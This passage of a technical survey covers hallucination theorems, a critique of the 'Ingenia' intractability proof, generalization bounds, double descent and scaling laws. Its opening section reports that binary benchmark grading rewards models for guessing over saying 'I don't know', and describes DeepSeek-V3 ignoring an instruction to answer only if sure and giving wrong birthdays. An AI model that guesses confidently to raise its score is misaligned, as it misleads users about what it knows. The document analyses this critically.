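Suppose two models know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 right. The guessing model wins by 64 points to 60, although it gave 36 false answers and the abstaining model gave none.

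Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine of them mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but it may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

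p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5, the penalty is one point. The cautious model in the example still scores 60, but the guessing model now scores 64 − 36 = 28. At t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points.

The mathematics is simple and correct, but the claim that test scores are the main reason hallucinations persist is empirical. The paper supports this claim with its survey of benchmarks, but does not compare models trained under the two scoring rules. A developer can also penalize false answers in training regardless of what public benchmarks reward, though its model would then rank lower.

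Search does not remove the incentive, because a model whose search finds nothing useful still scores better by guessing.

### Generation in the limit

Another group of theorems leaves out probabilities of error and concerns whether a program can learn from examples to produce only valid text. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) builds on a game that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced the same year. A "language" in this game is any infinite set of strings, and everything outside it counts as a hallucination. An adversary picks one language from a known collection and reveals its strings one by one, eventually showing them all. After each string, the program must produce one that the adversary has not yet shown. Nobody tells the program whether it was right. It succeeds if it makes no errors after some finite time.

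Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a program can succeed for every countable collection, meaning any whose languages can form a numbered list. The result was surprising because work since the 1960s had shown that, for most collections, no program can learn which language the adversary chose.

A small example shows why generating is easier. Let the strings be integers. The possible languages are "all integers from −1 up", "all integers from −2 up" and so on, together with "all integers". A program that always outputs a new positive number never errs, because every one of these languages contains all the positive numbers, though it may never identify the language.

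But such a program never produces a negative number, although every language in the collection contains at least one. Kalavasis and colleagues ask whether a program can also achieve breadth, the ability to produce every valid string it has not yet seen. They prove that for most collections, a large class of models, including those that write by predicting the next token, cannot both achieve breadth and avoid hallucination.

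In the number example, the adversary starts by revealing numbers from −1 up. A program with breadth must at some point be able to produce exactly the unseen numbers from −1 up. The adversary then reveals −2 and continues with numbers from −2 up until the program has adjusted to that language. It then does the same with −3, and so on. In the end, the adversary has revealed all whole numbers, but the program has settled on a smaller language infinitely many times. If the program instead treats all whole numbers as valid early on, it hallucinates whenever the true language has a lowest number.

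Both requirements are very strict. A model counts as hallucinating if it gives any invalid string a positive probability, however small. As Kalai and Vempala point out, language models commonly give every string some positive probability, so no theorem about breadth is needed to show that they hallucinate in this sense.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a program that also sees examples of invalid strings can achieve breadth without hallucination for every countable collection of languages. In the number example, learning that −4 is invalid rules out all but three of the languages. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback on wrong answers after pretraining may help real models in a similar way.

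### The hierarchy of hallucination rates

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, July 2026) relaxes the game by allowing infinitely many errors. It defines the hallucination rate as the long-run share of steps with a wrong output. A program that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on never stops making errors, but its rate is zero, because it makes only about √t errors in t steps.

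They prove that for some collections, a program can reach an error rate of zero but can't stop making errors altogether. For every rate above zero, up to 100%, there is a collection for which a program can achieve that rate but no lower one. For one collection, the adversary can prevent any program from ever producing a correct string.

A program can also produce many different falsehoods and still have a low hallucination rate if it keeps repeating a few correct strings. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore studied a version of the game without repetition and found a similar hierarchy. They found another when they combined the hallucination rate with breadth, which they measure as the share of the language that the program eventually produces. That share can be at most one half in the worst case, because the adversary may reveal the other half first.

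The hierarchy exists only for uncountable collections, since a program can stop making errors on every countable one. There are only countably many programs, so an uncountable collection must include languages whose valid strings no program can recognize. If each language in a collection has a program that recognizes it, the collection is countable, so the original result of Kleinberg and Mullainathan applies and the rates in the hierarchy place no lower limit on errors.

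### Which theorem a measured error rate bears on

A useful test of hallucination reports separately how often a model answers correctly, answers incorrectly and declines to answer. How these rates bear on a theorem depends on the theorem's definition of hallucination.

| Result | What counts as a hallucination | What a measured error rate can show |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Any answer other than the one correct answer | Nothing, because the theorem concerns all questions and some possible truth |
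| Suzuki and colleagues | An unacceptable answer, weighted by how often the question comes up | Whether errors are rare in practice, but not whether they ever stop |
| Kalai and Vempala | A false arbitrary fact in free text | A rate below the bound suggests miscalibration, if the assumptions hold |
| Kalai and colleagues | Any plausible error, with "I don't know" allowed as valid | The same, if the share of questions answered once in training is known |
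| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any possible invalid output, however improbable | Nothing, because the model may still be able to produce invalid strings |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | An invalid output, counted over infinitely many steps | Nothing, because a finite test does not determine a long-run rate |

The statistical bounds are the only ones that a measurement could test directly. The test would need a base model, a count of the facts that appear only once in its training data, and an estimate of its miscalibration. Public assistants have had further training, and many can search the web, so an error rate of 5% on factual questions would not refute the bound. An error rate of 40% would not confirm it either, because the errors may come from false training data or unusual questions.

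In one example from May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The bound covers arbitrary facts such as birthdays, but it does not explain why the model ignored the instruction. The argument about grading is more relevant to that failure, because it predicts that later training will leave models inclined to guess. Three attempts at one question are too few to give an error rate.

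They also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three, although the right answer is one. The model reads text as tokens of several letters, which makes counting single letters harder. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counts letters reliably by first spelling out the word. None of the theorems implies that DeepSeek-V3 had to make this mistake, since spelling follows a rule that a model can learn.

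## The claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that no method, present or future, can learn human-like behaviour from examples in a feasible amount of time. It concludes that people are wrong to claim human-level AI will inevitably arrive in the foreseeable future. The proof does establish a limit on learning, but only for methods that must cope with arbitrary data, and human behaviour may be much easier to learn.

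### Dr. Ingenia's task

In the proof, an engineer named Dr. Ingenia works under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can freely use any learning method and collect examples without error or bias. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so at least one program exists that behaves like a human.

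They encode each situation s as a string of n bits and each behaviour as a string of m bits. In each situation, some set Bₛ of all possible behaviours B counts as human-like, so a random choice is human-like with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. Dr. Ingenia must find a program A of at most K bits that does slightly better on randomly chosen situations:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. The method may fail often, as long as it succeeds with probability at least δ(n). Both ε and δ can be small, but they must not shrink faster than every power of 1/n. For yes-or-no decisions, a method would pass if it worked once in a hundred attempts and then produced a program that was right 51% of the time. They made the requirements this weak to strengthen their result. They argue that if even this task is intractable, real engineers with messy data must face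 an even harder one.

### The reduction

The proof is a reduction, which means it shows that a fast solution to AI-by-Learning would also solve a problem already known to be hard. That problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies random examples, each a string of n bits with a yes-or-no label, and a number k. It also comes with a promise that one of two cases holds:

- Some efficient program of at most k bits gets every label right.
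- No program of at most k bits, however slow, beats chance by more than a negligible amount.

The task is to decide which case holds. The hardness result comes from Hirahara's 2022 paper *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. The reduction takes four steps.

1. Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the bit strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
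2. Run the method many times, since a single run may fail. If each run succeeds with probability 1%, the chance that all of 500 runs fail is below 1%.
3. Test every resulting program on fresh examples. With 250,000 examples, the random error in the measured accuracy is about 0.1 percentage points, so a program that is right 51% of the time stands out clearly from one at 50%.
4. If the best program beats chance, a perfect program exists. If none does, the other case almost certainly holds.

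All this takes polynomial time, so a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. No such solution exists if randomized programs cannot solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time, which most complexity theorists believe but no one has proved. Van Rooij and colleagues call their result the Ingenia theorem.

The obstacle is computation more than data. If a perfect program of 1,000 bits exists, about 1,100 examples are almost certainly enough to rule out every program of that size that is less than 51% accurate. But checking every candidate could mean running about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs.

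### Decoys and makeism

Every existing AI system came from a fast procedure or from a slow one stopped early. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that none has solved AI-by-Learning and that all must deviate substantially from human behaviour. They call these systems "decoys" and say they seem human-like because the tests are not rigorous enough. They extend the argument to broad abilities such as language and reasoning, and to building a mind piece by piece. A fast way to learn and assemble the pieces, they argue, would also be a fast way to learn the whole.

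They argue that human-level AI is not inevitable, because a search is bound to succeed in practice only if somebody has a feasible procedure for it. According to their theorem, no such procedure can exist.

In cognitive science, they reject makeism, their term for the view that building a mind is sufficient, or even necessary, for explaining it. They want researchers to instead use the theory of computation to examine hypotheses about the mind. If a hypothesis implies that people solve an intractable problem, for example, researchers should look for a small revision that makes the problem tractable.

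Some of this advice holds without the theorem. Two programs can sort the same list into the same order by different steps, so you can't tell from the result which method produced it. Likewise, a system that behaved exactly like a person could work quite differently inside. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that something possible in principle may not be feasible soon.

### Any behaviour or human behaviour

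Guerzhoy raised the main objection in 2024 and published it in 2026 in the same journal as the original paper. He argues that the proof shows only that some data from an efficient process are too hard to learn. The formal definition of AI-by-Learning includes a distribution of situations and behaviours, but none of its conditions requires that distribution to represent human behaviour.

The gap is in the first step of the reduction, which gives the learning method examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves write that this problem has "no special connection to human cognition". Dr. Ingenia needs only a method that can learn human behaviour. Such a method might fail on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence would not contradict Hirahara's result.

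The theorem therefore rules out any single fast method that works for every distribution produced by a short, efficient program. To support the headline claim, it would have to rule out every fast method that works for the human distribution. In complexity theory terms, the theorem is average-case over situations but worst-case over distributions.

Cryptography gives an example of such a worst case. As *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) recounts, Leslie Valiant observed in 1984 that cryptographic assumptions imply that some functions are too hard to learn. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to produce answers that no efficient test can tell apart from coin tosses. A short program that contains the key computes every answer easily, but no efficient method can learn from examples to predict new answers better than chance. If people chose all their replies this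 way, nobody could learn to imitate them, but human conversation is full of regularities.

The difference is easy to see because the theorem sets a low bar. Suppose a program replies "I don't know" to everything, and this reply is acceptable in 1% of conversations. A random string of 100 characters is almost never acceptable, so the program beats chance by nearly one percentage point. As long as the share of conversations in which the reply is acceptable does not shrink too fast as conversations get longer, the program solves AI-by-Learning for human conversation. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless write that existing AI systems fail to meet their low standard.

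They also write that such systems will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". That can be true even of a very accurate system. If each situation is described by 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible situations, and a program that was wrong in one in a million would be wrong in about 10²⁴ of them.

*Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* proves a similar theorem and states its scope correctly. It considers programs that learn from examples to produce new works, such as music in the style of Beethoven or John Lennon, and proves that learning to create is intractable if a standard learning problem is. The theorem specifies that a learner must cope with a whole class of distributions, so it does not imply that Beethoven's style is hard to learn.

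### No free lunch

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, all learning methods are equally accurate on inputs outside their training data when their accuracy is averaged over all possible functions. This simpler case shows why a result about all distributions reveals so little about any particular one.

A yes-or-no function of three bits has eight possible inputs. If a method is given the right answers for five of them, there are 2³ = 8 ways to fill in the other three. For each of those three inputs, the answer is yes in four of these ways and no in the other four, so any prediction is right in exactly half of them. Averaged over all eight ways, a method that follows the pattern in its data does no better on the three inputs than one that always predicts the opposite.

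Now suppose the answer always equals one of the three bits, and the method must learn which one from examples. Any two such rules agree on only four of the eight inputs, so five examples are enough to identify the right one. A method that looks for rules of this kind gets all three unseen answers right. It does worse on some other functions, which keeps its average at one half, but that doesn't matter if those functions never come up. The method's preference for certain rules is called its inductive bias.

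The Ingenia theorem is the stronger of the two because it covers only data that a short program can explain, whereas most functions in Wolpert's average have no pattern. But neither theorem determines how well a given method will do on a given distribution, and Wolpert's applies to people as much as to machines.

The claim that no fast method exists is, taken literally, false for a single fixed distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program reproduces human behaviour. If that program fits into K bits, a method that ignores the data and prints the program solves the problem immediately. Nobody knows how to write this method, but a proof about every possible method has to cover it.

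### Barriers to a repair

A repaired proof would have to restrict the data to human behaviour, and Guerzhoy sees two fundamental barriers to this. One is that nobody has precisely defined "human-like". The proof would need a mathematical property of human behaviour that makes it hard to learn. Being the output of an efficient computation is not enough, because that is also true of data a child could learn.

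The other barrier is that every learning system has its own inductive bias, so how hard something is to learn depends on how well the method suits the data. For example, gradient descent fails to learn hidden parities that Gaussian elimination can find. A proof about language models would therefore have to establish which patterns transformers learn easily and show that human behaviour does not consist mostly of them.

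Another approach would be to find a subset of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. Guerzhoy objects that this subset is also difficult to define. Suppose 1% of all situations are yes-or-no questions about a cipher with an unknown key. A model that answered these at random and everything else correctly would still be right 99.5% of the time. Its wrong answers would not make it less human-like, since a person without the key would also have to guess.

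Some accounts of the conclusion leave room for easier cases. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, described learning a model of human cognition from examples as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Suitable assumptions about the models or the data could make the problem tractable. Van Rooij and colleagues recommend adding such assumptions when a theory of the mind implies that people solve an intractable problem.

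In a later article, van Rooij and Guest still advise researchers to recognize that AI systems are decoys and "cannot scale". This repeats the conclusion but doesn't answer Guerzhoy. To do that, they would have to connect the hard distributions in the proof to what people actually do.

### What the origin of humans shows

Van Rooij and colleagues sometimes state their conclusion more broadly, claiming that creating any system with human-level cognition is intractable. This broader version is open to Guerzhoy's objection that evolution, a physical process, produced human beings.

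The existence of humans is weaker evidence about learning from text. Evolution selected organisms by whether they survived and reproduced, over billions of years, with no human behaviour to imitate. Children do learn from other people, but they start with an inherited brain and can act on the world and see what happens. The existence of humans does not show that text contains enough information for human-level AI, or that gradient descent could extract it with a feasible amount of computation. It also does not contradict the Ingenia theorem, which concerns only learning from examples.

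People face intractable problems too. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* points out that choosing a rational action has special cases that are NP-hard or worse. People cope with the everyday cases, as they do with Fodor's frame problem, and a machine that learns from them may be able to do the same.

### Learning the meaning of "every"

Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) make a narrower claim about learning, which concerns words such as "every". In *Limits for learning with language models*, they argue that language models cannot learn certain basic properties of meaning, including entailment, as formal semantics defines them. A sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation in which the first is true. For example, "Every dog barks" and "Rex is a dog" together entail "Rex barks".

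More generally, they report a proof that language models cannot learn concepts beyond the first level of the Borel hierarchy, which sorts properties of infinite sequences by their logical complexity. In an endless series of draws of coloured balls, "some ball is red" is on the first level because a single red ball confirms it. "Every ball is blue" is also on the first level because a single ball of another colour refutes it. "Infinitely many balls are red" is on the second level because no finite number of draws can confirm or refute it.

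The hierarchy distinguishes only between properties of infinite objects. If the sequences have a maximum length, every property belongs to the first level, because reading the whole sequence shows whether it has the property. So the result does not imply that a model must misjudge an argument involving "every" in a text of ordinary length.

People cannot inspect infinitely many situations either. They establish an entailment with a finite proof, which exists for every valid entailment in first-order logic. A language model can also write such a proof, and a separate program can check it. Asher and colleagues conclude that models will work "without formal guarantees" on tasks that require entailment, but a model could still be right nearly every time without them.

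## Why learning theory did not predict that large networks would work

Learning theory also has guarantees that a method will succeed, but the standard guarantees get weaker as networks get larger. They concern generalization, which is how well a model does on examples outside its training data. A model's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong, and its test error is the share of new examples from the same source it gets wrong. The difference between them is the generalization gap. A program that memorizes its training examples and guesses at everything else has a training error of zero but a large gap.

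### The classical guarantee in numbers

The classical guarantee bounds the test error by the training error plus a term that grows with the model's capacity, meaning the range of functions it can represent. The simplest version measures capacity by counting the possible settings of the weights.

1. Choose one setting before seeing the data. Its training error on m random examples is like the result of an opinion poll of m people. The probability that it is lower than the test error by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²).
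2. Training chooses a setting after seeing the data, so it may pick one that did well only by luck. With M possible settings, the probability that any of them is off by more than ε is at most M × e^(−2mε²).
3. Set this probability to 1% and solve for ε. With 99% probability, every setting then satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln 100)/(2m))

For a small image-recognition network with 1,649,402 parameters and 50,000 training images, the term the bound adds to the training error would be 338% even if each parameter could take only two values. With ordinary 32-bit parameters, it is 1,913%. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the bound gives no information. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. Reducing the term to 10% would take 57 million training images even with two-valued parameters.

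A vacuous bound means only that the argument behind it cannot guarantee that a network will succeed, not that the network will fail. But such bounds agreed with a rule of thumb in statistics, that a model with more parameters than examples will fit the noise in its data and do badly on new cases.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained this network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the network again in the same way, without any of the usual safeguards against overfitting.

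| Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

A network memorized 50,000 random labels, and training took only slightly longer than with the correct labels. A larger network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

This result rules out every explanation based on capacity alone. A capacity bound depends only on the network and the number of images, which were the same in both runs. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy was about 90 percentage points, so any bound that holds for all labels must be at least that large. It therefore cannot show that the gap with correct labels is only 14 points.

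Assuming that training uses only a small, simple part of what the network can represent does not solve the problem either, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains. If training could reach only simple functions, the network could not have fitted the random labels.

The safeguards do not explain the result either. They include weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and random cropping of the images. Using both raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about three points, to 89.05%. On the larger dataset, the safeguards raised accuracy from 59.8% to 77.84%, but even the lower figure is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

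Memorizing takes surprisingly few weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can give any desired answers on n different inputs of d numbers each. The network reduces each input to a single number, and the inputs are ordered by that number. Each input has its own hidden unit, which outputs zero for all earlier inputs. One can therefore set each unit's weight in order, correcting the answer for its input without changing the earlier answers. For CIFAR-10, about 102,000 weights are enough.

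### Double descent

The rule of thumb about too many parameters also fails in a consistent pattern. As a model grows, its test error often falls, then rises until the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example, then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described this pattern in 2019 and called it double descent.

The peak appears even in linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose the inputs are independent random numbers and the training answers contain noise with a variance of 1. With n examples and p parameters, the noise adds p/(n − p − 1) to the average squared error when p is well below n, and n/(p − n − 1) when p is well above it. For 100 examples, this gives:

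| Parameters | Error added by the noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

When p equals n, only one setting of the weights fits all the data, and it usually needs very large weights to reproduce the noise. With many more parameters, infinitely many settings fit, and gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. The table covers only the error from noise. Small weights may also miss part of the true pattern, so the total error may not keep falling.

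A preference for small weights is therefore part of the explanation, but the size of the weights is a poor guide to which model will do better. Zhang and colleagues fitted a kernel method, which is a linear model applied to transformed inputs, exactly to a set of handwritten digits, and it got only 1.2% of new digits wrong. Preprocessing the images halved that error but increased the size of the weights from about 220 to 390.

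### Why a better count of settings may not help

The classical argument requires the training error to be close to the test error for all settings at once, a condition called uniform convergence. After 2016, many theorists tried to save the argument by counting only the settings that training is likely to reach. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that some of the resulting bounds got worse with more data. In their experiments on handwritten digits, training on 16 times as many images cut the test error by more than two-thirds but raised the bounds more than sixfold. The bounds depend on quantities such as the distance the weights move from their starting values, and this distance grew with the number of images. The bounds worsened most when training used a few images at a time.

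They also proved that for some tasks no such bound can work. In their simplest example, each input has a few coordinates that indicate its class and a great many that contain only noise. The trained model gives each input a score, and its answer is right if the score is positive.

- The informative coordinates always add 4 to the score.
- On a training example, the noise adds about 32, because training has stored that example's noise in the weights.
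- On a new example, the noise mostly cancels out. With 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates, it typically adds or subtracts about 1, so the classifier errs about once in 26,000 cases.

If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the informative coordinates still add 4, but the noise subtracts about 32, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed dataset is as probable as the original. Uniform convergence requires each classifier's error on nearly every dataset, including the reversed one, to be close to its test error. Any uniform convergence bound must therefore be close to 100%, although the real test error is close to zero.

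Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network trained to tell apart points on two spheres of slightly different size. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them. They conjecture that training finds a boundary between classes that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities around the training examples. Random new examples almost never land in these irregularities.

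These are constructed tasks, and the result does not rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with weight decay. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence is necessary for a class of functions to be learnable in general, but may still fail to explain why one training method works on one distribution. The Ingenia theorem leaves a similar gap between all distributions and the one of interest.

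### Bounds based on compression

A different way of counting does give useful guarantees. Before seeing the data, choose a code that describes every possible network as a string of bits, with no string being the beginning of another. Then allow each network a share of the 1% failure probability according to its length, so that a network with a description of K bits gets a share of 2^(−K). These shares add up to at most 1, and the earlier argument now gives

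test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln 100)/(2m))

This bound depends on how far the trained network can be compressed, not on its number of parameters. If the CIFAR-10 network could be compressed to 10,000 bits without changing its answers, the added term would be 26%. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels cannot be compressed that far, since the labels alone contain about 166,000 bits, so its added term is at least 107%. The bound can therefore distinguish the two runs, which capacity bounds cannot do.

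*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtained the first informative bounds of this kind for language models, including some with more than 800 million parameters. It restricts training so that a short description is enough to specify the trained model. Larger models had better bounds and could be compressed better relative to their performance. The paper presents this as disproving the claim that larger models are merely better at repeating their training data.

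These bounds limit only the average error of next-token predictions on new text from the same source as the training data, and only for the compressed model. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), the models with informative bounds in the earlier work wrote ungrammatical text. The newer paper counts each token, rather than each document, as a data point. This makes m far larger, so milder compression is enough, and the paper reports informative bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters. A low average error on tokens still does not guarantee that a model's statements are true or that it can solve a given problem.

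The bounds also can't forecast how well a network will work, because someone must train and compress it before computing them. By then, an ordinary test gives a tighter guarantee. With 10,000 new test images, the first step of the classical argument alone puts the true error at most 1.5 percentage points above the measured error, with 99% probability. The compression bounds are useful mainly as an explanation, because they show that a trained network can be much simpler than its number of parameters suggests.

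### Infinitely wide networks and the learning rate

Theorists can make some predictions about a network before training it by studying networks with infinitely many units in each layer. Differences between individual units then average out, much as the pressure of a gas does not depend on any one molecule. These predictions depend on how the starting weights shrink as the layers get wider.

If the starting weights of the last layer shrink in proportion to 1/√width, the most obvious choice, then in the limit of infinite width each weight changes so little during training that the network's output is a linear function of the changes. Training then follows the equations of linear regression, and theorists can often calculate the test error accurately. But the hidden units respond to each input almost exactly as they did before training, so the network learns no new features. Real networks do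 learn features and often need fewer examples as a result. Making the last layer's starting weights smaller, in proportion to 1/width, forces the hidden units to change and gives a more realistic limit.

This theory helps set the learning rate, which determines the size of each training step. A unit that adds up signals from n others starts with random weights, so positive and negative terms largely cancel and the sum grows only as √n. A training step moves the weights in directions aligned with the input, so the effects of the n changes add up and their total grows as n. If the width n rises from 256 to 8,192, the same step in each weight has 32 times the effect, and dividing the step by 32 compensates for this.

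The maximal update parameterization applies such corrections to every layer. This lets engineers find a good learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one, as *Tensor Programs V* (2022) proposed. Simon and colleagues reproduce that paper's results for transformers of different widths. The best learning rate fell as width increased under the usual scaling, but stayed nearly constant under the maximal update parameterization.

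The theory does not fully explain why this works so well. It describes what happens as width goes to infinity, but the width of a real model is far smaller than the size of its dataset, and the method depends on how quickly the best settings stop changing as width grows. The theory also predicts only how to train a model, not what the trained model will be able to do.

### The case for a learning mechanics

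Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that results like these are the beginnings of a scientific theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe averages over many weights and examples, and typical cases instead of worst ones. They cite five lines of evidence:

- **Solvable cases.** Theorists can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly. Networks with several layers but only linear operations, for example, learn the strongest patterns in their data first. Many real networks also learn simple functions before complex ones.
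- **Limits.** Networks become easier to analyse when their width or depth goes to infinity.
- **Empirical laws.** Simple formulas describe some overall measurements, such as scaling laws for the loss. Another such law concerns the sharpest curvature of the loss, λ. When each step uses all the training data, λ tends to rise to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stay there. On a simple parabola, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so above 2/η every step overshoots by more than the last.
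- **Training settings.** Theory can separate the effects of choices such as the learning rate and the batch size, the number of examples per step. Doubling both and halving the number of steps leaves basic gradient descent on almost the same path.
- **Common behaviour.** Different networks often arrive at similar solutions. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting point.

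The evidence that different networks behave alike is less settled than the rest, because how similar two networks appear internally depends on the measure researchers use.

One objection is that decades of work have not produced a theory. Simon and colleagues reply that the most interesting systems are recent, that experiments are now quick and cheap, and that sciences usually take decades to develop. Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are far simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues agree, but expect partial theories to be useful long before a complete one exists, citing the learning rate as an example. Some critics want a theory of data instead, but Simon and colleagues think the field needs both. They also doubt that AI will soon work out the theory without people, and argue that a theory people can follow would help them oversee AI.

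Simon and colleagues concede that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". Engineers still find most of their methods by trial and error. The five lines of evidence also concern training much more than abilities. They compare learning mechanics to physics and the study of a model's capabilities and goals to psychology, and they place these two fields farthest apart. So even a successful learning mechanics might not predict whether the next model can write a correct proof.

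### Testing in place of understanding

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) explains how the field advanced without such a theory. It distinguishes conceptual rigor (clear definitions), epistemic rigor (well-founded scientific understanding), and operational rigor (reliable performance in practice). In aircraft design, operational rigor rests largely on known physics, but in AI, Nguyen writes, it "substitutes for" prior understanding.

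Medicine also uses treatments that nobody fully understands. Nguyen argues that AI differs because developers can link testing more closely to improvement. They can measure a model's score, change the model and measure again, thousands of times if necessary, whereas ethics and cost prevent doctors from treating patients this way. A method can therefore improve steadily without anyone knowing why it works.

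The substitution works only as far as the tests represent the intended use. Nguyen mentions image classifiers that recognize cows much more reliably on grass than on a beach. A test with only pasture scenes would not have revealed this problem. He thinks understanding matters most for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because alignment requires knowing what a system will do in untested conditions.

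Nguyen disagrees with Simon and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. He also counts infinite-width theory and scaling laws as real predictive successes, and he thinks the current dominance of testing may not last. The main difference is that Nguyen stresses how few such successes there are, while Simon and colleagues stress that the number is growing.

### Why full access has not been enough

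Researchers can record every weight and training example, and they know the exact equations that training follows. Few sciences have such complete access to what they study. But running those equations means training the network. Predicting the result without training the network requires a shortcut, and these systems are too complex for most shortcuts.

Part of the complexity is in the data. Nobody can write down a formula that separates photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, which is why people train networks to do it. Theorems about training need a mathematical description of the data, and theorists usually assume data much simpler than real text or images. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Black Box* that classical theory assumes independent examples from a single source, whereas language models learn from a mixture of web pages, books and code.

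Training is also nonlinear, so the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of many others. Theorists can handle networks that are linear in either their inputs or their weights. All practical networks are linear in neither, and theorists can handle only special cases of these. They also have no agreed level of description. A chemist can usually explain a reaction in terms of molecules without considering quarks. Nguyen points out that when a network makes a mistake, it is often unclear whether to look for the cause in single units, the interaction of layers, the training method or the data.

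Finally, the bounds in this field assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, and there is no generally reliable way to detect inputs that come from a different one. Checking whether an input appeared in the training data is too strict a test, because most questions people ask a language model are worded differently from anything in that data. A photograph of a cow on a beach looks ordinary to a person, but it can be unfamiliar enough to mislead a classifier. Changes to an image that are too small to see can also make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence. Without a measure of which differences matter, no one can tell whether even a tight bound on the average error applies to the question a user is about to ask.

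## Scaling laws predict loss better than abilities

Engineers can often forecast a large network's loss before they train it, although theorists cannot yet calculate how good the network will be. They train a series of small models, fit a formula to the results and extrapolate to the large one. This formula, called a scaling law, relates loss to the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used. Nobody has derived it from first principles for real language models.

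### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and positions. When data were plentiful, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

They found similar power laws for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computation, with an exponent of 0.050. Under a power law, doubling the parameters always multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2^(−0.076) or about 0.95, whether the model is small or large. Because the exponents are small, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters, or about a million times as much computation.

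Varying the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. Kaplan and colleagues also tested the models on text unlike their training data, such as books and Wikipedia. The loss there was higher by a roughly constant amount and improved at about the same rate. The bounds of learning theory cover only new text from the same source as the training data, so they don't guarantee this result.

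Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers on how to use more computation. Their laws implied that a developer with ten times as much should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Developers trying to scale up their models followed this approach. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and the later model Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

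### The Chinchilla formula

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found instead that the model and its training data should grow in equal proportion.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which engineers usually lower gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models. Partway through such a schedule, the loss is higher than it would be if the run had been planned to end there, so training on less data looked less effective than it was. Most of the earlier models were also much smaller, and the curve of the best achievable loss bends slightly, so projections from small models differ from projections from large ones.

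Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula for N parameters and D training tokens:

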